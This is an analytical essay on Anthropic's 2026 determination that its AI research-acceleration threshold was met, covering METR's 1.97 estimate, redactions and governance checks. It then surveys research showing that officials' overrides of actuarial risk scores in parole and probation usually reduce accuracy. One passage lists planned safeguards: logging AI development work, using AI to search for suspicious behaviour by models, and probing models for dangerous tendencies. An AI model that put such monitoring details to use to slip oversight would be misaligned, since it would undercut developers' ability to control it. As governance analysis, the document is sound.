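### An estimate of 1.97

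In August 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers from its models, covering February to July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company was less confident than before because its models had saturated its best task-based tests.

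This time Anthropic used leading indicators, signs of progress that appear before the finished models do, as METR had recommended after the February survey. Anthropic wrote in the public report that the indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but it believed that its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. That came close to conceding that the condition about AI's role was met, so the determination depended mostly on whether progress had doubled.

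METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from Anthropic's own figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, just under the threshold of 2 (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In the policy's example, that would be a gain of about 76-fold in a year instead of 81-fold, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell those apart. According to the private version, quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that describing the result as roughly two would have told readers more.

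The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than two. But many readers would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was some way below two, and they could not have learned otherwise until METR's review came out on November 5, almost twelve weeks later.

The determination had more support than the wording. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

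The burden of proof had also shifted since the 2025 policy, which required the higher safeguards if there was a plausible chance that a model was over a threshold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the research threshold met only "if we determine" that the conditions hold. The company could therefore comply with its policy while publicly reporting that it was below two, even if it thought it plausible that it had passed two.

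### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR also studied how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. The team saw test scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves.

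Much of the evidence Anthropic could publish came from its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. All rows below except the first and last give estimates comparing the pace of progress since October 2025 with the earlier pace.

| Source of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| One leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97× |
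| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other ways of analysing them | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Index scores, with all developers' models included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× unsurprising |
| Staff's view of their own productivity, October | About 12× |

The interval in the main analysis is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR saw two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

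The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace. If that pace was, say, 20% faster than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6. The staff's figure of 12 comes from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. It describes the staff's own work, so it doesn't contradict the other estimates, and it is close to the tenfold increase needed to double progress in Cotra's model.

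METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. As an example of how AI might help, one researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried many more of their ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

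Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. The conclusion is a fair reading of the central estimate, since the policy only requires AI's role to be plausible. But the estimate is too imprecise to show that progress had doubled, and much of the evidence METR used to go beyond the index is not public.

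METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, describe where redactions mattered and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but it said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

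Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The safety argument is sound, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research could spread the danger that the threshold concerns. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction.

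### Met by expectation

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic declared the threshold met in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares. The prospectus's wording changed over two weeks. In the first version, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), dated October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Zinner compared the versions and found that on November 2 the company added that it had already failed to notice one in time. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

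On November 10, Anthropic wrote that it had determined the threshold was met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said explicitly that it had not based this on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as over the threshold. By November 12, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The determination may have appeared in the prospectus first partly because investors can sue if a prospectus is misleading.

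Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before the filing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards for approved users in biology and cybersecurity. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

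In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted Anthropic's decision on its higher biology threshold but objected to its decision on the AI research threshold, under a heading that accused the company of gaslighting its readers. He found the AI research decision hard to reconcile with METR's estimate from a few days earlier. More generally, he thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data for these decisions and then relies on intuition, usually with good results.

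The two November documents can both be right, as Zinner points out, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. This difference was a problem in Anthropic's system cards well before November. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold and was not close to replacing its researchers. In September, it wrote that Claude Fable 5.1's ability to accelerate research was "in line with current trends". If the trend itself was approaching double speed, a model that kept up with it could take the company over the threshold, and checking each new model against the last one would not reveal this.

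There is a good case for using a forecast. Benchmark scores show how fast research was going when a company developed its current models, so by the time they show a doubling, it has already happened. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, which makes Anthropic's expectation more credible.

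Outsiders can hardly check the forecast, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. METR saw forecasts for future models during its assessment, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing them.

The word "expect" also gives Anthropic considerable freedom over when to declare the threshold met. The word was already in the policy in August, when Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it believed AI was helping to sustain the faster pace. A slight further acceleration would have been enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic may not have expected one, since it thought its estimate was probably too high. Still, declaring the threshold met in August would have been about as easy to defend as the decision it made in November.

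The November determination was cautious, but it was not an upward override, because the rule allowed Anthropic to act on an expectation and no evaluation result required the opposite decision.

### What the determination changed

The determination did not require Anthropic to pause. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow. The policy lists what the company plans to do at this threshold:

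- Carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers.
- Keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models.
- Assess its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, partly by examining their inner workings.
- Become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its established bug-bounty programmes combined.
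- Publish Risk Reports on this work, with review by at least one outside expert.

Some of this was under way long before November, since Anthropic had announced in April that it had launched the security research projects. As with novel weapons, the harder measures are recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not commit to adopting alone. They include security strong enough to stop teams backed by leading states, and controls that even the chief executive could not get around. Because the determination commits Anthropic to so little, it was easier to make and is weaker evidence of caution than OpenAI's two-week pause in training.

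Two stronger commitments apply to "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for models that cross the research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon develop one, it must delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match or exceed their overall safety, again delaying if necessary. A forecast could trigger the first commitment, which covers a model that the company will "imminently develop". But Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either commitment's conditions are met. With several competitors close behind and no agreed way to verify their safeguards, it may never have to delay development under either commitment.

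### Who approves, who reads and who can object

Specialists at Anthropic draft each Risk Report, and colleagues look for weak arguments and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

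The board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report only when "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already create, plays a major role in the decision to proceed. Requiring more approval for that argument makes sense because any company in a race can use it. But if Anthropic based the August determination on an estimate of its own progress, the rule would not have covered it, and the two executives could decide by themselves whether 1.97 was below the threshold.

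The Responsible Scaling Officer has a particularly wide role, which includes proposing changes to the policy, making "judgment calls on policy interpretation", and approving development and release decisions with the chief executive. The officer needs the board's approval to rewrite a threshold but not to interpret the policy, and OpenAI's dispute over "in conjunction with" showed how much can depend on an interpretation. Anthropic also pays for an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review checks only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

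Employees provide another check. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance could read the full Risk Report. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to share it with at least 200 employees, while the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some evidence. Two hundred readers could still notice if the public version gave a misleading impression, as METR did with "less than a factor of 2". But the policy has no rule for choosing them, and a group made up mostly of managers would be a weaker check than one that included the researchers who produced the data.

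Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or by name. At least one recipient must be an executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer, and if a report concerns the officer, at least one must be a board member. Anthropic must investigate promptly, protect the person who made the report from retaliation, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it found baseless. It must promptly tell the board about a confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but it need not tell the public. In March, Anthropic published the detailed procedure, which also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

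These protections are solid for someone who has seen a rule broken. They would do less for an employee who thought the August wording was misleading, because the company had arguably followed its policy. If someone writes that kind of disagreement down, it is better raised through the internal criticism that goes to the board.

When outside review is required, reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They receive the whole report, except anything Anthropic must legally withhold, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They judge whether the redactions in the public version are justified and whether any relate to a disagreement with the company. They can publish criticism freely as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

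But Anthropic guarantees this full review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic therefore has to submit to the review only after finding that a model crossed the research threshold, which is the finding an outsider would most need to check. The August report didn't qualify. The next report may not qualify either, because the November determination was based on future models. Still, skipping outside review would be hard to justify, since Anthropic lists it among its plans for this threshold.

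Since April, the Trust has been able to demand a review at any time. It did not do so for the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should at least do so for the next one. METR's 2026 reviews were done under separate agreements, and their terms varied. Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's review of the February report but did not, and it redacted nothing. It had the same powers over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of a different part of the August report, and again redacted nothing. For the study of acceleration, METR controlled its conclusions and had far better access, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence.

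Anthropic now plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises them access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It also proposes regular public figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If Anthropic had published such figures before August, outsiders could have questioned the claim of "less than a factor of 2" without waiting for METR.

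## What happens when officials override statistical risk scores

AI developers have made too few decisions about dangerous capabilities to show how often overriding a test result leads to a more accurate judgment. Criminal justice agencies have made hundreds of thousands of comparable decisions. They give people on probation or parole a statistical risk score, let officers override it, and can check a few years later who reoffended. Most studies of these overrides found that they made the predictions less accurate.

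### Experts against formulas

This research grew out of an older question in psychology about whether an expert or a formula better predicts people's behaviour. Psychologists call the expert's method "clinical", even when the expert is a parole officer. Grove and Meehl describe it as reaching a conclusion informally, "in the head". An actuarial formula uses fixed steps, based on what happened in past cases, to turn recorded facts into a prediction.

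*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes one of the first comparisons of statistical prediction with expert judgement. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about men seeking parole in Illinois, such as whether they had ever held a job, and gave each man a point for every favourable one. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, as did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared the rule with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. The rule's predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Its predictions of a violation were right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51%. The rule did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction, and it gave an answer for every man, while the psychiatrists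 called some cases uncertain.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies like this in a 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and found that formulas were seldom worse than experts and often much better. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues analysed 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the expert in 6% to 16%. The experts' experience made no difference, and they did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a 13% advantage for formulas across 48 comparisons. By Recht's count, 52% of those comparisons favoured the formula, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the expert.

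A 10% advantage is useful but not enormous. If experts are right about 60 people in 100, the formula is right about 66. Harris, in *What Community Supervision Officers Need to Know About Actuarial Risk Assessment*, relays the objection that many of the studies followed only people whom an institution had released, so they could not test the experts' judgment about those it had kept. The experts may also have had less information than the formula. Viljoen thought the quality of the evidence on violence and offending was unclear enough to justify reviewing nine earlier reviews.

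Recht argues that the way researchers score predictions almost guarantees the formula's success. They judge predictions by average accuracy, and for people with identical records, the prediction with the best average is the group's past rate. Suppose that 100 people have the same record and 30 will reoffend. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between each prediction and the outcome (1 for a new offence, 0 for none), so lower is better. Predicting 30% for everyone scores 0.21.

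Now suppose an officer meets all 100 and predicts 60% for 25 of them and 20% for the other 75. If the two groups do reoffend at those rates, the score improves to 0.18. If the difference isn't real and both groups reoffend at 30%, the score worsens to 0.24. The officer can beat the formula only by knowing something relevant that the record leaves out.

### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that experts sometimes know something that justifies overriding a statistical prediction. In his best-known example, an actuarial table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the table. The override is safe because a doctor can confirm the fracture, the 90% figure does not already reflect it, and hardly anyone with a broken leg goes to the cinema.

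Most facts that make a case seem special are much weaker than a broken leg, and an officer who overrides too readily can do more harm than good. Suppose a yes-or-no formula is right in 80% of ordinary cases, but 10 people in 1,000 have a broken leg that makes it wrong. An officer notices 9 of those 10 but also sees an exception in 5% of the ordinary cases, or about 50 people. The formula is right for about 40 of those 50. If the officer reverses its answer for everyone who seems to be an exception, the overrides correct 19 predictions (the 9 real exceptions and 10 ordinary cases the formula got wrong) and spoil 40. If the officer saw false exceptions in only 1% of ordinary cases, the overrides would correct 11 predictions and spoil 8.

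Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that people see too many exceptions to a formula's conclusions. When experts were free to depart from a formula, they overrode more of its correct conclusions than its incorrect ones. They thought that experts who overrode formulas less often might gain an advantage, but that nobody had studied this properly.

Harris attributes the problem partly to general habits of thought. People neglect how common an outcome is once they have any detail about the individual, even an irrelevant one, and they overestimate the chance of events that are easy to remember. An officer who once supervised someone who later committed a notorious crime is likely to see a resemblance to that person in others. Helmus (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism*, adds that people who assess offenders typically never hear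 how their predictions turned out, so they have little chance to learn which exceptions were justified.

Meehl argued that when experts insisted a case was different, or said they felt surer than usual, someone should count how often they had been right when they said so. If the statistical table had done better, he thought the experts should be ignored.

### The federal study

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examines overrides of risk scores for 259,571 people under US federal supervision after a conviction. Officers score each person on 15 risk factors, such as criminal history, employment and drug use. The total, from 0 to 18, places the person in one of four risk levels, which determine how closely an officer supervises them. Officers can move someone to another level if they think the score does not reflect the person's risk.

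Officers overrode the score for 27,480 people, or 10.6%, and about 99% of those overrides raised the person's risk level. Nearly half were made under a policy that let officers raise the level of people with sex offences. Officers moved 93% of that group to the highest level, including nine in ten of those whom the score had placed at the lowest. People whose current conviction was for a sexual offence made up 3% of everyone in the study but 26% of those with overrides.

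The researchers measured the effect on accuracy using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5. Here is an invented example with five people.

| Person | Reoffends | Level from the score | Level after one override |
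|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Carl | No | 2 | 2 |
| Dina | No | 1 | 4 |
| Ed | No | 1 | 1 |

Pairing each reoffender with each person who did not reoffend gives six pairs. The score ranks five pairs correctly and ties on Ben and Carl, so its AUC is 5.5/6, or 0.92. When an officer moves Dina from level 1 to level 4, both of her pairs are ranked incorrectly and the AUC drops to 0.58. Raising Ben to level 3 instead would have made every pair correct. Putting all five people at level 4 would give an AUC of 0.5, because every pair would be a tie.

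The federal results resemble Dina's case much more than Ben's. These figures cover only the people with overrides.

| Reason for the override | People | AUC, original level | AUC, adjusted level | New arrest within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 13.6% |
| Other policy grounds | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 23.8% |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 15.0% |
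| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 15.0% |

Officers moved 17,001 people they judged the most dangerous into the highest level. Within two years, 16.9% of them had a new arrest, slightly below the 18.9% for everyone in the study.

In the same data, about 2,870 of those 17,001 people had a new arrest. If officers had instead filled the same number of places with the people who had the highest original levels, choosing only from those with overrides, they would have included about 3,390 people with a new arrest. That is roughly 18% more for the same amount of supervision, assuming the supervision itself did not change who reoffended.

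Officers also had to explain their discretionary overrides in writing, and few cited a decisive fact that the score left out. The most common reason, in 25% of cases, was drug or alcohol problems, which the score already counts. Over half of the reasons concerned something the score already measured, including criminal history, employment and bad company. Cohen and colleagues call this double-counting. They suspect that officers thought the tool gave these problems too little weight. But the tool's designers can check those weights against thousands of outcomes, while officers have only an impression from their own cases.

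### The same result in other places

Researchers have found the same pattern with other tools and other places. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) covered 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff overrode the risk level set by the score in 15.4% of cases, nearly always to raise it, and the adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

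McCafferty (2017), in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, also found that overrides reduced accuracy, but only slightly, among young people in Ohio. Cohen and colleagues, who review this study, report that staff overrode just 7% of cases and that the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant. Overrides may do less damage when they are rare, though a tool's overall accuracy is bound to change less when staff alter fewer of its results.

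The Minnesota study is the closest to an AI company's procedure, because a committee made the decisions. Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism* summarises the research by Grant Duwe and Michael Rocque. Before the state releases someone convicted of a sex offence, a warden, a police officer, a treatment specialist, a caseworker and a victim services professional meet to assign a risk level. They consider the statistical score and anything else that seems relevant, such as a serious illness or a stated intention to reoffend. For people released in 2012, they overrode the score about half the time, and despite the committee's range of expertise, its risk levels predicted new sexual offences significantly worse than the score did.

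| Place | Share of cases overridden | Direction | Accuracy after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal system (Cohen and colleagues) | 10.6% | About 99% upward | Lower |
| Ontario (Orton and colleagues) | 15.4% | 94% upward | Generally lower |
| Minnesota (Duwe and Rocque) | About half | Not given | Lower |
| Ohio, young people (McCafferty) | 7% | Not given | Slightly lower, not significant |
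| Canada (Guay and Parent, 2018) | 6.5% | 61% downward | Lower |

The last row comes from a study of 3,646 people that Cohen and colleagues also describe. Staff in that sample lowered more risk levels than they raised, and accuracy still fell, which suggests that excessive caution was not the only problem.

*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools. In the studies that separately analysed people whose risk levels were overridden, the AUC fell from 0.674 before the override to 0.593 after it. This means that in pairs of one person who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, the original levels ranked about 67 pairs in 100 correctly and the adjusted levels about 59. Chance would give 50, so the overrides removed nearly half of the tools' improvement over chance.

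Some of this evidence is weaker than the sample sizes suggest. Only 26 of the 650 people in the Minnesota study were rearrested for a sexual offence, and the comparison of overrides used 441 of the 650, so a few different outcomes could have changed the result. Some researchers also had a stake in the tools. Duwe had helped develop Minnesota's, and Wormith received royalties from one closely related to Ontario's. But these problems can't easily explain the findings as a whole, because the studies used different tools in at least two countries, and almost none found that overrides helped.

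### Crimes that supervision prevents

The more serious problem is that an override changes how a person is treated as well as the label in the file. Suppose an officer correctly sees that a low-scoring man is dangerous and raises his risk level. The frequent meetings and drug tests that follow keep him out of trouble. In an AUC calculation, this good decision looks like a mistake because he was rated high risk and did not reoffend.

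Cohen and colleagues consider and reject this explanation, pointing out that 15.0% of the people with overrides had a new arrest whether they are sorted by original or adjusted risk level. The rate had to be the same, because sorting the same people differently doesn't change how many were arrested. The figure can't show how many would have reoffended under lighter supervision.

Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied the effects of overriding risk scores in *Striking a Balance*, a working paper on parole in Georgia. They used the random assignment of parole officers to people whose scores were close to the boundary between two supervision levels. Some officers were more willing to override than others, so two people with nearly the same score could end up under different levels of supervision by chance, which is close to a real experiment. Among 8,352 such cases, officers overrode the score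 upward 1,254 times and downward 941 times.

Upward overrides reduced new arrests over the following three years, and downward overrides had no significant effect. This is the best evidence in favour of overrides, and it suggests that upward ones work better than the AUC studies indicate. It doesn't show that officers chose the right people. If close supervision reduces offending for almost anyone near the boundary, officers could have achieved the same reduction by choosing people there at random. A better test would check whether the people they picked benefited more than others with the same score. The result for downward overrides is encouraging for agencies short of staff, but a study with 941 of them could miss a modest increase in crime.

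More supervision can also do harm. McCafferty cites research in which young people offended more after the justice system treated them as riskier than they were. An officer who raises someone's risk level as a precaution may therefore make reoffending more likely.

### Adding a second instrument

Helmus is firmer than most researchers and thinks assessors should never override the results of a risk scale. She accepts that no scale covers everything, but recommends that assessors who want to consider more information use another structured scale. For example, Static-99R, the most widely used tool for sexual offending, relies on fixed facts about a person, while STABLE-2007 covers things that can change. Using both predicts better than using either alone.

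A second scale usually brings a small improvement. Its questions and scoring rules are fixed, so an assessor has to ask the same things about everyone and cannot raise a concern only when a person seems frightening. Researchers can also test it. They have not settled how best to combine two scales, although averaging seems reasonable if both are about equally good. If the scales disagree sharply, Helmus advises more caution about the conclusion.

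Tools that structure an expert's judgment without fully replacing it have also sometimes done well. Harris describes a Canadian study of 188 men, nearly all with a violent conviction, in which one such tool, the HCR-20, had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.79 and 0.61 for the two actuarial tools. But the researchers got the 0.82 by adding up the item scores. In normal use, the assessor considers the items and then makes a personal judgment, as Orton and colleagues explain. The result is therefore better evidence for the checklist than for the assessor's judgment.

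Assessors sometimes have no valid tool. When Helmus wrote, no actuarial scale existed for women who had committed sexual offences, and she considered professional judgment the best way to assess them. Using the men's scale would have seemed more rigorous than professional judgment, but it would not have been.

### Overrides that are not about prediction

Frechette and Lussier (2023), in *Betting Against the Odds*, studied 15,744 people in Quebec and found that overrides were rare and clustered in a few combinations of circumstances. They concluded that staff overrode scores when they thought a person's predicted risk didn't match what it would take to manage that person, so some officers may not be trying to improve the prediction.

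In the federal data, officers cited an electronic monitoring condition in 9% of the discretionary overrides whose reasons the researchers coded. A person who wears a monitor needs more of an officer's time, however likely they are to commit a new crime. In another 10%, officers cited that the person was new to supervision. The officers may not have been predicting anything in these cases, so it would be unfair to call their overrides bad predictions.

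Overrides might also be defended as a way to prevent severe crimes. The federal study counted any new arrest, whether for shoplifting or rape, while an officer who raises the risk level of someone with a sex offence is presumably worried about another sex offence. An agency might reasonably accept many false alarms to prevent one. But the Minnesota study measured new sexual offences, and overrides still made the predictions worse. An agency that wants to be more cautious about severe crimes can instead lower the score at which everyone moves up a level. For the same number of false alarms, this would identify more dangerous people than letting officers choose whom to move by instinct.

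Agencies could avoid much of this confusion by recording separate decisions about a person's risk and supervision. An officer could then give a low-risk person extra meetings because of a monitor without calling that person high-risk. Google DeepMind did something similar when it kept Gemini 3 Pro's cyber safeguards in place after finding that the model was below the threshold.

### The limits agencies set

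Federal policy already had most of the limits on overrides that one might suggest. It said overrides should be rare and listed four groups for whom officers could use a policy override: people with sex offences, people with a pattern of violence, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. To override a score for any other reason, an officer had to write a full justification. A supervisor had to review and approve every request.

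These limits did not prevent the problems that Cohen and colleagues found. The worst results came from one of the approved grounds, the sex-offence policy, which left the adjusted risk levels barely better than chance. Discretionary overrides, which needed a reason specific to the person, reduced accuracy much less. The policy rested on an unproven belief that general risk tools do not work for people with sex offences. Later research found that the federal tool did work for them and that many of them reoffended less often than other people under supervision. The federal system has since changed the rule, and officers must now complete a thorough background investigation before assigning a level.

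So a list of permitted grounds is only as good as the evidence for each ground. A bad ground on an official list can do more damage than a single officer's bad judgment, because every officer applies it. Requiring supervisors' approval evidently did not solve the problem either, since they approved thousands of overrides that counted the same facts twice. A supervisor who shares the officer's training and fears will probably find the same reasons convincing.

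Duwe and Rocque propose limiting the size of overrides as well as the grounds for them. A limit of one level, for example, would have stopped the federal officers from moving thousands of people straight from the lowest level to the highest, and any single mistake would have done less harm.

Developers of these tools recommend that staff override no more than 10% of assessments, and perhaps no more than 2% or 3%. The federal rate of 10.6% was just over 10%, and Minnesota's was about five times as high. Cohen and colleagues say that research has yet to establish the best rate. A high rate is still a useful warning, because the exceptional facts that justify an override are rare. If staff override half of all scores, either the tool is bad or staff don't trust it, and the agency should find out which.

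Cohen and colleagues advise against banning overrides, even though they think their own study could support a ban. Officers who can't override the tool may adjust the answers they enter until it gives the risk level they want, or closely supervise a low-risk person without recording it. Open overrides leave a record that people can study later, and they don't corrupt the data used to improve the tool, as manipulated scores do. If a test result triggered a fixed response that AI developers couldn't override, they would be similarly tempted to choose and run tests in ways that produce the result they want.

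### How much applies to AI developers

The case for following a formula is much weaker for AI because the cut-offs are not derived from known outcomes. Minnesota built its tool from the records of 2,535 people whose later offences it knew. Anthropic based the cut-off of 2.8 in its trial of Claude Opus 4 on an analysis of threats, and nobody had data on which models had later helped someone build a weapon. The cut-off was therefore a fixed rule but not an actuarial one. When Anthropic treated a result of 2.53 as too close to the cut-off, it was replacing one expert judgment with another, and a century of research on formulas gives no reason to prefer the original cut-off.

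Recht warns that even good statistical rules go out of date, and that some medical risk scores become ineffective within a few years. Tests of AI models can become ineffective within months. Saturation is the closest equivalent in AI to a broken leg, because the score doesn't reflect it and it can make a high score almost meaningless. Developers can easily check for it by giving the same test to older models that people have used widely without serious harm. Because tests go out of date so fast, justified overrides should be more common in AI than in parole, and limiting them to 2% or 10% of decisions would make little sense. Under a 2% limit, a company that makes ten determinations a year could not override even one of them.

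AI developers may also err in a different direction. Harris notes that people who make decisions about offenders tend to err on the side of public safety, which helps explain why nearly all the federal overrides raised the risk rating. The public will blame an officer for a crime by someone rated low-risk, but rarely for supervising a harmless person too closely. AI developers worry about blame too, but commercial pressure also gives their staff a reason to underrate risk.

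Helmus describes evidence that when lawyers hire experts to assess an offender, the experts' scores tend to favour the side that hired them. The effect was much smaller for Static-99R, which has detailed scoring rules, than for a psychopathy checklist that leaves more to the assessor's judgment. An AI company's staff are in a similar position when they assess its products, because the company pays them. Detailed rules for grading a red-teaming exercise or a survey could therefore reduce bias even if nobody knows the right pass mark.

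The same human weaknesses probably also affect judgments about AI models. Helmus cites research by Kahneman and Klein, who found that experts' intuition is reliable when their field is predictable, they have a lot of practice and they quickly learn whether they were right. People who judge dangerous capabilities have none of these advantages. They can also count the same evidence twice, as the federal officers did. A biologist who is alarmed by how fluent a model's answers are may be reacting to the same knowledge that already gave it a high score on the written questions. The biologist's opinion adds more if it concerns something the test left out, such as whether the model noticed a contaminated sample in a photograph.

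Meehl recommended counting how often people are right when they override, but AI developers can't easily do this. If a company classes a model as dangerous and adds safeguards, the absence of an attack doesn't show whether the classification was correct. Companies also make far too few decisions for a reliable comparison. Distinguishing a method that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time normally takes about 290 decisions by each. A company that made 30 a year would need almost ten years to collect one set, and its tests would have changed many times by then.

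Developers could partly check their overrides against later, better tests. Anthropic expected that more testing would not change its decision on Claude Sonnet 4, and it could record whether that was right. Google DeepMind could do the same for its decision to clear Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. If a developer wrote down the reason for every override and its staff's confidence before the later tests, then recorded the results, it would start to learn which kinds of reasons are reliable. People who did not make the original decision should run those tests, because those who did may just repeat their earlier judgment.

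## Limits and records for overrides in banking, forecasting and hiring

International rules already require banks to identify the credit ratings that staff have overridden and to track how those ratings perform. Such records could show whether overrides work. Researchers have also measured overrides in sales forecasting and hiring, at companies that gave staff much more freedom to override.

### One loan under the Basel rules

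The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank regulators, sets international standards for the capital that banks hold to absorb losses. A bank with its regulator's approval can use its own ratings of borrowers to calculate how much capital it needs. It needs less for borrowers it rates as safer, so a downward override (a change to a lower-risk grade) saves the bank money and may help its staff close a deal.

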